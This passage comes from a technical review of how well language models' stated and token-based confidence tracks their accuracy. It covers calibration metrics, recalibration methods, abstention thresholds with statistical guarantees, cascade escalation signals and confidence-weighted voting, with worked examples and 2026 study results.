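This comparison is not quite fair, because outcomes near fifty-fifty are harder to predict. Someone who is right 25% of the time and always states 25% confidence gets a lower, and therefore better, Brier score than someone who is right 60% of the time and always states 60% (0.24). It is better to compare each model with a constant report of its own accuracy, which requires no knowledge of which answers are right.

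| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

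By this standard, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave somewhat useful confidence scores. The scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were about as useful as a constant. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores were much worse than a constant, and an operator would do better to ignore them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 tie for the top score, but Gemini's score owes more to accuracy and Claude's owes more to how well its stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A weighting scheme depends on that separation.

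ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That particular contrast is thin, since the two leading Brier scores differ only after the third decimal place. Other pairs of models make the point better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both right about 69% of the time, yet their Brier scores were 0.145 and 0.213.

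Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but did not improve further at high effort (0.121). Newer models were not reliably better, since the worst of the 15 was among the most recent.

The human comparison used one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question, so it cannot show how people in general would do. The paper also gives this person's overall accuracy as 70.5%, but the accuracies it lists for the four categories average 66%. The "unknowable" questions seem easier to guess than intended, because models stated about 25% confidence on them but were right far more often. The paper treats this as underconfidence in the models, but it may equally be a flaw in the questions, if the wrong options were less plausible than the right one.

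### Small models on a hard exam

The largest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy come from small models. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. They asked 500 questions, each in five differently worded prompts, and requested a confidence score in a follow-up. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points.

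| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

These figures imply that the models' stated confidence averaged roughly 85–98%, even though they got most of the questions wrong. For Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, the token probabilities gave a reasonable indication of likely errors, which the stated confidence did not.

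The accuracies may be too low, though, because the scoring software read only the first character of each reply and so marked a reply that opened with "The answer is C" as wrong. On another exam, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that a prompt that invited reasoning cut measured accuracy from 80% to 14%, and that better scoring of the same replies recovered nearly all of the loss. Even if the real MMLU-Pro accuracies were twice as high as those in the table, the gaps would still be about 31 to 63 points.

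On four easier datasets, the five models' stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities and sometimes worse, which again fits the hard-easy effect.

The audit also found that under one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B almost never gave a confidence score that software could read. On a sentiment test, it did so for 0.2% of the questions. Published calibration figures leave such replies out, but a working system has to handle them. If it treats a missing score as zero confidence, it discards good answers, and if it assumes full confidence, it accepts bad ones.

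### Evidence on newer models

Two documents from autumn 2026 touch on the calibration of Anthropic's more recent models, but neither compares stated probabilities with results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports a test of factual knowledge in which the model may decline to answer. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1, and declining 0. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57.

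Under this rule, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so the test checks the model's confidence only at that threshold. A model could average 0.57 by answering 57% of the questions, all correctly, or by answering every question and getting 78.5% right, so the average alone is little evidence of how well confidence tracks accuracy. The comparison with the earlier Mythos 5 is more informative. Mythos 5.1 declined less often and gave both more right and more wrong answers, for almost the same average. Its additional answers were therefore right only about half the time, which is the point where answering stops raising the expected score.

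Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding after an exercise on biological risks that Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it overestimated how original a minor variation on existing work was. This is a judgment by expert graders and can't be converted into an expected calibration error (ECE). It suggests that a highly capable model can still misjudge its own output on open-ended work, where no answer key exists.

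### Two ways to recalibrate

*Temperature scaling*, which Chuan Guo and colleagues popularised for neural networks in 2017, recalibrates a model's confidence with one number, the temperature *T*. For a single confidence score *c*, the software divides the log-odds, ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), by *T* and converts the result back into a probability. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. The operator chooses the *T* that makes the corrected scores best fit the labelled outcomes.

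*Isotonic regression*, a more flexible method, replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level, as long as a higher confidence never maps to a lower accuracy. Where the data break this condition, the method merges the neighbouring levels. For example, if answers at 0.50 were right 6 times out of 15 and answers at 0.80 only 8 times out of 25, both levels would become 14/40, or 0.35.

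In the example of 100 answers, accuracy already rises with confidence, so isotonic regression has nothing to merge and gives the same corrected scores as before.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | After temperature scaling (*T* = 1.82) | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| ECE (originally 0.125) | | 0.045 | 0 |
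| AUROC (originally 0.71) | | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Temperature scaling removes about two thirds of the calibration error. It cannot do better here because a score of 0.50 has log-odds of zero, so dividing by any temperature leaves it unchanged. AUROC stays at 0.71, though isotonic regression can shift it slightly by merging score levels into ties.

Temperature scaling cannot change scores of exactly 100%, because their log-odds are infinite. It would therefore do little for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave 100% on most questions in Dai and Wang's tests, unless the operator first lowered those scores to, say, 99%. Isotonic regression can adjust scores of 100% without that step.

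### How many labels recalibration needs

The flexible method needs far more data. In the example, only 25 answers had a stated confidence of 0.80, and 15 of them were right. The 95% margin of error around the observed 0.60 is therefore about 19 points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 370 labelled answers at that confidence level. Only a quarter of the model's answers are at that level, so the operator would have to label nearly 1,500 questions.

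Temperature scaling estimates a single number, the temperature, from all the labels together, so it can work with few labels. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) had a model called Jev sort customers' messages into 77 categories. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Fitting the temperature on 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third.

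That gain is useful for an afternoon's labelling, but two thirds of the error remains. The result also comes from a company blog and covers one model on one narrow dataset, where the 50 labelled messages were much like the rest. An operator with 50 labels should probably fit a temperature, while isotonic regression becomes practical with several thousand.

### When the questions change

A correction based on one set of labelled questions can fail on other questions even if the model's behavior hasn't changed. The model in the noise example was perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of hard and easy questions, so recalibrating it on that test would not have changed its scores. On the test with 80 hard questions and 20 easy ones, more of the questions that seem easy are actually hard. The model's answers at 0.80 are right only 67% of the time, and its answers at 0.60 are right 53%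 of the time.

In the Berkeley and USC study, GPT-4o's confidence on BoolQ was 8 points too high. An operator might correct for this by subtracting 8 points from every score.

| GPT-4o | Stated confidence | After subtracting 8 points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 93% | 85% | 85% |
| SciQ | 92% | 84% | 97% |
| LSAT-AR | 86% | 78% | 36% |

The correction works on BoolQ because it was derived from that dataset. On SciQ it raises the error from 5 points to 13, because GPT-4o was already underconfident there. On the logic puzzles it helps a little, but the remaining error is over 40 points. A temperature or an isotonic curve fitted on BoolQ would have the same problem, because the model states similar confidence on all three datasets while its accuracy varies widely.

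Training a model to predict its own accuracy doesn't always make its confidence track its accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their real accuracy. In other domains it tracked the consistency of their answers instead, meaning how strongly a model favoured one option over the rest. Consistency is often a fair substitute for accuracy, but a model that reliably picks the same wrong option will then be confident in it.

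An operator can limit the damage by fitting a separate correction for each type of question and labelling a small random sample of recent answers every week or so. If only 67 of 100 sampled answers with a corrected score of 0.80 are right, the mix of questions has probably changed and the old correction no longer applies. A sample of 20 would be too small to tell, because 13 or 14 right answers are common even when the true rate is 80%.

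## Using a confidence threshold to abstain or to call a stronger model

When an answer's confidence score falls below a set threshold, a system can abstain or, in a cascade, pass the question to a stronger model. Abstention works if the low-scoring answers are the ones most likely to be wrong. A cascade also requires the stronger model to do better on the questions it receives.

### Coverage and the error rate

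*Coverage* is the share of questions that a system answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, show why comparing two systems requires accounting for coverage. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers per 100 questions (0.05 against 8), but the second gives more right ones (72 against 4.95). Neither count shows which model is better at choosing what to answer, since the second might also be 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

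In the earlier example, the model gave 60 of its 100 answers at a stated confidence of 0.95, 25 at 0.80 and 15 at 0.50. Any threshold that accepts at least one answer therefore gives coverage of 60%, 85% or 100%.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong | Error rate | Error rate expected from stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 9 | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.70 | 85 | 19 | 22.4% | 9.4% |
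| 0.40 | 100 | 28 | 28.0% | 15.5% |

A *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate against coverage. In this example, the error rate rises from 15% at 60% coverage to 28% at full coverage. If the scores were random, the curve would be flat at 28%. If they ranked the answers perfectly, the 72 right answers would come first, so the curve would stay at zero up to 72% coverage and then rise to 28%.

Recalibration does not change this curve, because the same 60 answers still rank highest. It does correct the operator's expected error rate from 5% to 15%, but the operator could also learn this by grading the 60 answers. Abstention therefore depends more on how well the scores rank answers than on how well calibrated they are.

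Ties also limit the operator's choice. No threshold makes the system answer exactly 75 of the 100 questions. To reach 75, the system could add 15 of the 25 answers at 0.80 at random, which would add about six errors and bring the error rate to 20%. No threshold achieves an error rate of 10% unless the system answers nothing. Real models can be worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 for most questions in Dai and Wang's tests, and even the strictest threshold would have left an error rate of 21%.

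### Training a model to abstain

A developer can instead train a model to say that it doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues compared one such method, TruthRL, with a threshold on the original model's confidence, using three open models and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with −1, and gives 0 for abstaining. The researchers set each threshold to give the same coverage as the trained model, then checked how many of the withheld answers were really wrong. (In the example above, a threshold of 0.90 withholds 40 answers, of which 19 are wrong, or 47.5%. Withholding answers at random would give 28%.)

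When token-probability confidence determined which answers to withhold, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. When agreement among repeated samples determined it, 85% were wrong, about the same as TruthRL's 84%. TruthRL still made fewer errors at the same coverage, but because its answers were better, not because it was better at choosing when to abstain.

The researchers then trained the models only to answer accurately and afterwards applied a threshold to a score from a probe of the models' activations. The average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage. With this approach, an operator can also adjust the threshold for each application, whereas TruthRL's coverage hardly changed even when the researchers retrained the model with different rewards for abstaining.

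### Asking the model to check its answer

In self-verification, a model judges its own answer in a second pass. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Phalod compared P(True), rather than a written confidence number, with a length-normalised token score from the first pass. The test used two multiple-choice datasets, ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions) and TruthfulQA.

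The best result was for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge. At 80% coverage, its error rate was 0.369 with the token score and 0.271 with the self-check. Its error rate without abstention was 0.398, so withholding only wrong answers would have reduced it to 0.248. These figures imply that about 91% of the answers withheld using the self-check were wrong, compared with about 51% using the token score.

The self-check ranked answers better than the other score, with an AUROC of 0.886 against 0.555, but it was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.239 against 0.166. The same was true of the classifier that Alves and Vermeersch trained, which also ranked answers better but was worse calibrated.

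However, the length-normalised score was a weak baseline. Another token score, the sum of the log-probabilities with no length adjustment, had an error rate of 0.235 at 80% coverage and needed no second pass. That is lower than the 0.248 of a perfect ranking, which is possible because this score also selected different, more accurate answers. When errors were limited to at most 10%, the self-check still did better, letting the system answer 46% of the questions, compared with 33% for the summed score and 1% for the length-normalised one.

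On TruthfulQA, the self-check made three of the five models worse than the length-normalised score did.

| Model, on TruthfulQA | Error rate without abstention | At 80% coverage, token score | At 80% coverage, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.471 | 0.444 | 0.395 |
| Phi-2 | 0.532 | 0.501 | 0.494 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.561 | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.599 | 0.565 | 0.592 |
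| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.735 | 0.722 | 0.775 |

TinyLlama's self-check tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones (its AUROC was 0.363), so abstaining at random would have worked better. For Qwen-1.5B, the outcome depended on the prompt, and a slightly different wording lowered its error rate to 0.508.

Phalod suggests that a model may detect when its reasoning is shaky but not when a fluent answer is false. This fits the results, since TruthfulQA collects common misconceptions, and a model that has learned one will probably also judge it to be true. But the two datasets differ in other ways, and the experiment does not isolate the cause.

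### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Nine errors in 60 answers is an error rate of 15%, but with so few answers the true rate could easily be higher. An operator who must stay below a fixed limit therefore needs an upper bound on the true rate. The *Clopper–Pearson bound* is the highest true error rate consistent with the observed count at a chosen level of confidence. For nine errors in 60 answers and 90% confidence, it is about 23%, so the operator cannot certify a limit of 20%. With 18 errors in 120 answers, also 15%, the bound falls to about 20%.

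*Learn-then-Test* uses such bounds to choose a threshold. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that proposes candidate thresholds on one half of the labelled data and tests them on the other half, from the strictest to the loosest. Testing stops at the first candidate whose bound exceeds the limit, and the system uses the last one that passed. If none passes, it abstains on everything.

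Suppose the 100 answers are the second half of the data, the candidate thresholds are 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, and the limit is 25%. The 0.90 threshold passes because its bound is 23%. At 0.70, 19 of 85 answers are wrong. The observed error rate is 22.4%, but the bound is about 29%, so this threshold fails. The system therefore uses 0.90 and answers 60% of the questions. The procedure guarantees that if an operator repeated all of it with fresh data, the chosen threshold would have a true error rate above 25% at most one time in ten.

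Strict limits on the error rate require many labeled answers. To certify with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10%, an operator needs at least 29 labeled accepted answers, even if all of them are right.

Learn-then-Test is closely related to *conformal* methods, which also use held-out labelled data to set a limit and make no assumption about how the scores are distributed. These guarantees hold even when confidence is poorly calibrated, although an unreliable score leads to a stricter threshold and lower coverage. The guarantees do require *exchangeability*, which roughly means that the labelled and future questions come from the same source, so shuffling them together would make no difference.

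Skipping the ordered tests and taking the loosest threshold that looks safe on the labelled data can lead to an error rate above the limit on future questions. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. As the threshold loosens, each additional right answer lowers the observed error rate and each additional wrong one raises it, so the rate can dip below the limit by luck. A search for the loosest passing threshold tends to find these lucky dips. The researchers constructed a case in which a published rule of this kind exceeds its limit, even though the labelled and future questions come from the same source.

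Their remedy begins with a threshold that has a proven safety margin and allows only a limited number of further answers. The proof assumes that no two scores are equal, so the procedure breaks ties with a random number. Stated confidence takes only a few round values, so the procedure would have to choose randomly among many answers with the same score, such as 95.

An operator also has to check which error rate a guarantee covers. In the example, nine errors are 15% of the 60 answered questions but 9% of all 100. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, use the rate over all questions because it lets them add up the errors from each model in a cascade. They report their main results at a limit of 0.45, which is too loose for most uses because it would allow the cascade to accept wrong answers on 45 of every 100 questions.

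### When the questions shift

A guarantee no longer holds once the questions come from a different source. In the previous section's example of easy and hard questions, a threshold of 0.80 would let through 20% errors on the even mix but 33% when 80 of the 100 questions were hard.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, used conformal risk control to set a single threshold that was meant to keep the error rate within 10% in at least 95% of trials. After the mix of questions shifted, the error rate exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials.

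Even without a shift, it did so in 9% to 11% of trials for three open models on ARC-Challenge. The researchers attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. Two other causes seem at least as likely. Their rule takes the loosest of 100 thresholds that pass, which is the shortcut described above. They also measured each error rate on a finite test set, where the measured rate can exceed 10% by chance even if the true rate does not.

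They then set separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, so that a majority of easy questions could not mask a high error rate on the hard ones. Without a shift, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials. Coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B. The average error rate was about 2%, far below the 10% limit, so the method withheld many answers that the limit would have allowed.

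Separate thresholds help only with the kinds of question the operator foresaw. Saeed and colleagues say that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts. They tested models that choose from a fixed list of options, using shifts such as new topics, reworded options and lists without the right option. Certified thresholds on a score trained to predict errors exceeded a 10% limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, and certified thresholds on the model's highest option probability exceeded it in 5 to 15.

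Monitoring the models' confidence can also miss a shift in the data. When only the frequencies of the correct labels changed, it missed shifts that a simple count of the predicted labels detected 95% to 99% of the time.

### Low confidence and the value of escalation

Low confidence from the small model in a cascade indicates only that it may be wrong, not that the large model will be right.

Suppose a small model answers 60 questions, 30 with low confidence and 30 with high confidence. It gets 10 of the low-confidence questions right and 18 of the high-confidence ones. The large model would get 12 and 28 right, respectively.

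| Policy | Right, low-confidence group | Right, high-confidence group | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model answers everything | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Escalate the low-confidence group | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Escalate 30 questions at random | 11 | 23 | 34 |
| Escalate the high-confidence group | 10 | 28 | 38 |
| Large model answers everything | 12 | 28 | 40 |

The small model is right more often when it is confident. But sending its low-confidence questions to the stronger model gains only two right answers, while sending the same number chosen at random gains six. Most of the low-confidence questions are too hard for either model. An operator who could withhold answers would do better to abstain on these questions than to pay for a second attempt.

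If the large model instead got 20 right in each group, its total would still be 40, but escalating the low-confidence group would now give 38 right answers and escalating the other group only 30. Confidence is a good guide to which questions to escalate when the large model's accuracy does not fall much on the questions the small model often gets wrong.

Wittawat Jitkrittum and colleagues studied this condition in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023). According to Sun and colleagues, the paper's analysis bases the decision to defer on both the first model's confidence and the possible benefit of using the next model. Considering that benefit matters most when the next model is a specialist that improves some answers much more than others.

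Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, gives an exact formula for a cascade of two models. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the accuracies of the small and the large model. AUROC₁ measures how well the small model's confidence ranks its own right answers above its wrong ones. AUROC₂ measures how well that same confidence ranks the questions the large model gets right above those it gets wrong. Averaged over all possible escalation rates, the gain in accuracy over random escalation is

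*a*₁(1 − *a*₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − *a*₂(1 − *a*₂)(AUROC₂ − ½).

In the example, AUROC₁ is 0.63 and AUROC₂ is 0.80. The first term is 2/60 and the second is 4/60, so escalation by confidence gives on average two fewer right answers in 60 than random escalation. The small model's confidence predicts the large model's successes better than its own. A score that mainly reflects how hard a question is for every model can therefore have a respectable AUROC but help little in a cascade.

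### A test of escalation signals

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested cascades of this kind at Cisco. Their main experiment used 250 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and two of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers per problem from the small model and measured how much the answers disagreed in meaning, a signal called semantic entropy. They compared this signal with the token-probability confidence of a single answer, but did not test stated confidence.

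| Signal on GSM8K | AUROC for "the small model is wrong" | AUROC for "escalation fixes the answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among ten samples | 0.871 | 0.734 |
| Token-probability confidence | 0.647 | 0.648 |
| Difficulty of the problem | 0.649 | 0.522 |

Disagreement was much better at identifying the small model's mistakes than at identifying the ones the large model would correct, because both models failed on 43% of the problems. A study that reports only how well a signal identifies the small model's mistakes therefore overstates the signal's usefulness for escalation.

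The last row of the table is a control for difficulty, because a signal that only tracks difficulty adds nothing if an operator can judge difficulty more easily in another way. For GSM8K, the researchers measured difficulty by counting the lines of calculation in the official solution, which a working system would not have. Disagreement among samples still did much better than this count, so it carried information about the particular problem beyond its measured difficulty.

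On made-up arithmetic problems, the same control reversed the conclusion. Disagreement among ten samples per question predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another, about as high as on GSM8K. But a simple rule that multiplied the number of digits by the number of operations, both visible in the question, scored 0.839 and 0.830 without any sampling, so the ten samples gave no clear advantage.

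Token-probability confidence did even worse on the arithmetic problems, predicting errors with an AUROC of 0.43 in both runs, which is below chance. The uncertainty range for each figure includes 0.5, but all four measurements (two runs, two targets) fell below it. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that harder problems lead to longer written working, full of predictable words that raise the average token probability where the answer is least reliable. In an earlier pilot with 15 problems, the same signal had an AUROC of 0.857, so a small trial could have persuaded an operator to rely on it.

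As their other control, they calculated how much a perfect router could gain. A perfect router is right whenever either model is right, so it can beat the large model only on questions where the small model is right and the large one is wrong. These made up 8.8% of the GSM8K problems but only 2.1% of the arithmetic ones. There were none in a preliminary sample from PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. Both models failed on 72% of that sample, usually because neither had learned the fact, which escalation cannot fix.

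On GSM8K, the small model solved 37.2% of the problems and the large model solved 48.4%. Sending the 56% of problems with the most disagreement to the large model gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 43.5% when the same share was chosen at random. The cascade beat the large model alone because it kept some of the small model's right answers on problems the large model would have got wrong.

That advantage may not carry over to other settings. An accuracy of 48.4% on school mathematics is surprisingly low for a model of this size, and the limit of 256 tokens per answer may have cut off some of its solutions. If so, the large model would make fewer mistakes with a longer limit, and the cascade would have fewer to avoid.

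### The cost of finding out

The ten samples also made the cascade more expensive than the model it was meant to save on. If one answer from the small model costs 1 unit, one from the large model costs *γ* units, and the system draws *k* samples before it escalates a share *r* of the questions, each question costs *k* + *rγ* on average. This is less than *γ*, the cost of always using the large model, only if

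*γ* > *k*/(1 − *r*).

With ten samples from the small model and an escalation rate of 56%, the cascade breaks even only if a call to the large model costs about 23 times as much as a small-model sample. Pishehvar and colleagues estimate from the models' sizes that it costs 12 times as much. By that estimate, the cascade cost as much per question as 16.7 small-model samples, 39% more than sending every question to the large model.

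Five samples worked almost as well as ten. The AUROC for the small model's errors was 0.865, compared with 0.862 for ten samples in the same experiment. With an escalation rate of 55%, the cascade cost 11.6 units and had an accuracy of 52.0%, making it now slightly cheaper than the large model and still more accurate.

A confidence score that needs only one answer from the small model has a large cost advantage. At an escalation rate of 56%, using the small model first saves money if the large model costs more than about 2.3 times as much. Token-probability confidence comes with the answer, and stated confidence adds at most a short second request, so either can still be a better choice than a stronger signal that needs several samples.

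The researchers also tried a method that needs less computation, which looks up similar past questions and checks how the models did on them. On the arithmetic problems, it predicted the large model's successes with an AUROC of 0.908. But the researchers noticed that similar-looking arithmetic problems were nearly always equally difficult, and correctly predicted that the method would fail where this wasn't the case. On GSM8K, its AUROC was 0.518, close to chance.

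### Adding more models

Bouchard tested whether a chain of several stronger models works better than a single one. The test covered eight models, five datasets and nine scores. Five of the scores came directly from token probabilities, and four were simple predictors trained on labelled answers. Bouchard left out stated confidence because asking for it takes an extra call.

At the same budget, the best cascade of two models was 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, so the 60-question example is an unusually bad case. But allowing three, four or five models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest average gain was 0.43 points.

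Simulated scores help explain this. Bouchard created scores with an AUROC of 0.9 that depended only on whether the current model was right. With these scores, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five datasets. The gain disappeared when the scores had the same AUROC but also reflected difficulty shared by all the models. When the scores reflected shared difficulty most heavily, escalation did worse than random on three datasets. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, it was 1.8 points worse, even though the score's AUROC on the first model's answers was still 0.90.

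An operator with labelled questions can train a predictor to estimate directly how much escalation would improve the answer. Among scores based on the text of the question and answer, predictors trained on this target gave two-model cascades a larger gain than predictors trained on the first model's correctness, by 1.3 to 2.7 points on four of the five datasets, and an equal gain on the fifth. The labels take more work, because someone has to run and grade both models on every training question.

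### Degraded inputs

Poor-quality inputs can disrupt a cascade. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) studied this with image classifiers, where researchers can add measured amounts of noise or blur. The small model passed an image to the large one if its highest class probability was below 0.7. On clean images from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, the cascade was 92.2% accurate, close to the large model's 94.1%.

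With mild noise, the large model was still 84% accurate and the small one 67%, but the small model's confidence no longer identified the right images to pass on. The researchers estimate that the cascade lost about 19 points of recoverable accuracy as a result. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, severe noise reduced both models to less than 10% accuracy, and no escalation rule could have helped.

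When the images in a sequence got steadily worse, the cascade's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%, yet the share of images it sent to a stronger model also fell, from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%. Its predictions also changed less from one frame to the next. An operator who monitored only costs and stability would have missed the drop in accuracy, because both measures improved.

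These were small image models, and language models may respond differently to typing errors or badly scanned documents. But the same failure is possible wherever confidence stays high as inputs get worse. An operator could not detect it from the escalation rate or the confidence scores, and so has to grade a random sample of the answers that the small model did not escalate.

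## Weighting votes by confidence

A voting system collects several answers to the same question, from one model or from several, and picks one of them. In a weighted vote, each answer adds its weight to the option it supports, and the option with the highest total wins. If two "yes" answers have weights of 0.6 and 0.5 and one "no" answer has a weight of 0.9, "yes" wins by 1.1 to 0.9. A majority vote is the special case in which every answer has a weight of 1.

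Bad confidence scores can do more damage in weighted voting than in abstention. A badly chosen weight can replace a right answer that most voters gave with a wrong one from a single confident voter, whereas a badly chosen abstention threshold can only withhold good answers or release bad ones.

### Log-odds weights

Suppose a question has two options, X and Y, which are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. Each voter is right with some probability *p*, whichever option is the right one, and the voters make their mistakes independently. If X is right, the chance of seeing a particular set of votes is the product of *p* for every voter who chose X and 1 − *p* for every voter who chose Y. If Y is right, the two factors swap places. Dividing one product by the other gives

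(product of *p*/(1 − *p*) over the voters for X) ÷ (product of *p*/(1 − *p*) over the voters for Y).

X is more likely than Y whenever this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so X is more likely whenever the sum of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) over its voters is larger than the sum over Y's voters. The best possible rule is therefore a weighted vote in which each voter's weight is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the *log-odds weight*. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush derived this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman discussed it in *Optimizing Group Judgmental Accuracy in the Presence of Interdependencies* (1984).

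| Chance of being right | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

A voter who is only guessing has no weight, and a voter with a stated confidence of 0.99 outweighs eleven voters at 0.60. The weights rise fastest near certainty, where models' stated confidence tends to cluster. Raising confidence from 0.95 to 0.99 adds more weight than raising it from 0.50 to 0.80. At 1.00 the weight is infinite, so software has to cap reports of full confidence at an arbitrary value.

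For questions with *K* options, *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best weight is ln((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)), which adds ln(*K* − 1) to every voter's log-odds. Agreement counts for more when there are more options because two mistaken voters are less likely to pick the same wrong one. The proof assumes that errors are independent and that options are shuffled, so that each voter's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong labels. Under those assumptions, no other rule, weighted or not, is more accurate.

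### What one overconfident voter does

Log-odds weights are only as good as the probabilities used to compute them. Suppose voter A is right 60% of the time but always has a stated confidence of 0.95, while voters B and C are each right 70% of the time and have a stated confidence of 0.70.

| Weights | A | B and C together | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1 | 2 | 74.2% |
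| Stated confidence (linear) | 0.95 | 1.40 | 74.2% |
| Log-odds of stated confidence | 2.94 | 1.69 | 60.0% |
| Log-odds of true accuracy | 0.41 | 1.69 | 74.2% |

With log-odds weights from the stated numbers, A overrules B and C even when they agree, so the group is exactly as accurate as its worst member. With any of the other weights, two voters who agree always win. The chance that at least two of the three are right is

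0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 2 × (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.742.

A controls the outcome once its reported odds exceed the product of the other two voters' odds, which is (7/3)², or about 5.4, and corresponds to a confidence of 0.845. Reporting 0.84 would therefore leave every decision the same as in a majority vote, but reporting 0.85 would lower the group's accuracy by 14 percentage points if A is right only 60% of the time. If A is right 95% of the time, letting it decide would raise accuracy from the 88.9% of a majority vote to 95%, a gain of about 6 points.

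More options reduce the danger slightly. With four options, A's vote still outweighs the combined votes of B and C, 4.04 to 3.89, but with five options, B and C outweigh A when they agree.

Linear confidence weights look safe in the table because, with three voters and two options, they give the same result as a majority vote, which also means they can't improve on it. A voter's confidence in its chosen option should be at least 0.5, so any two voters who agree have a combined weight of at least 1, and the third can't exceed that. The only exception is a possible tie, when one voter states 1.00 and the two who disagree with it each state 0.50.

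Accurate confidence can help a lot when it varies from question to question. Suppose each of three voters has a 90% chance of being right on a random half of the questions, guesses on the other half, and truthfully reports which it is doing. A majority vote and a vote with linear weights are each right 78.4% of the time. Log-odds weighting gives guesses no weight and raises accuracy to 85.9%.

### Repeated answers from one model

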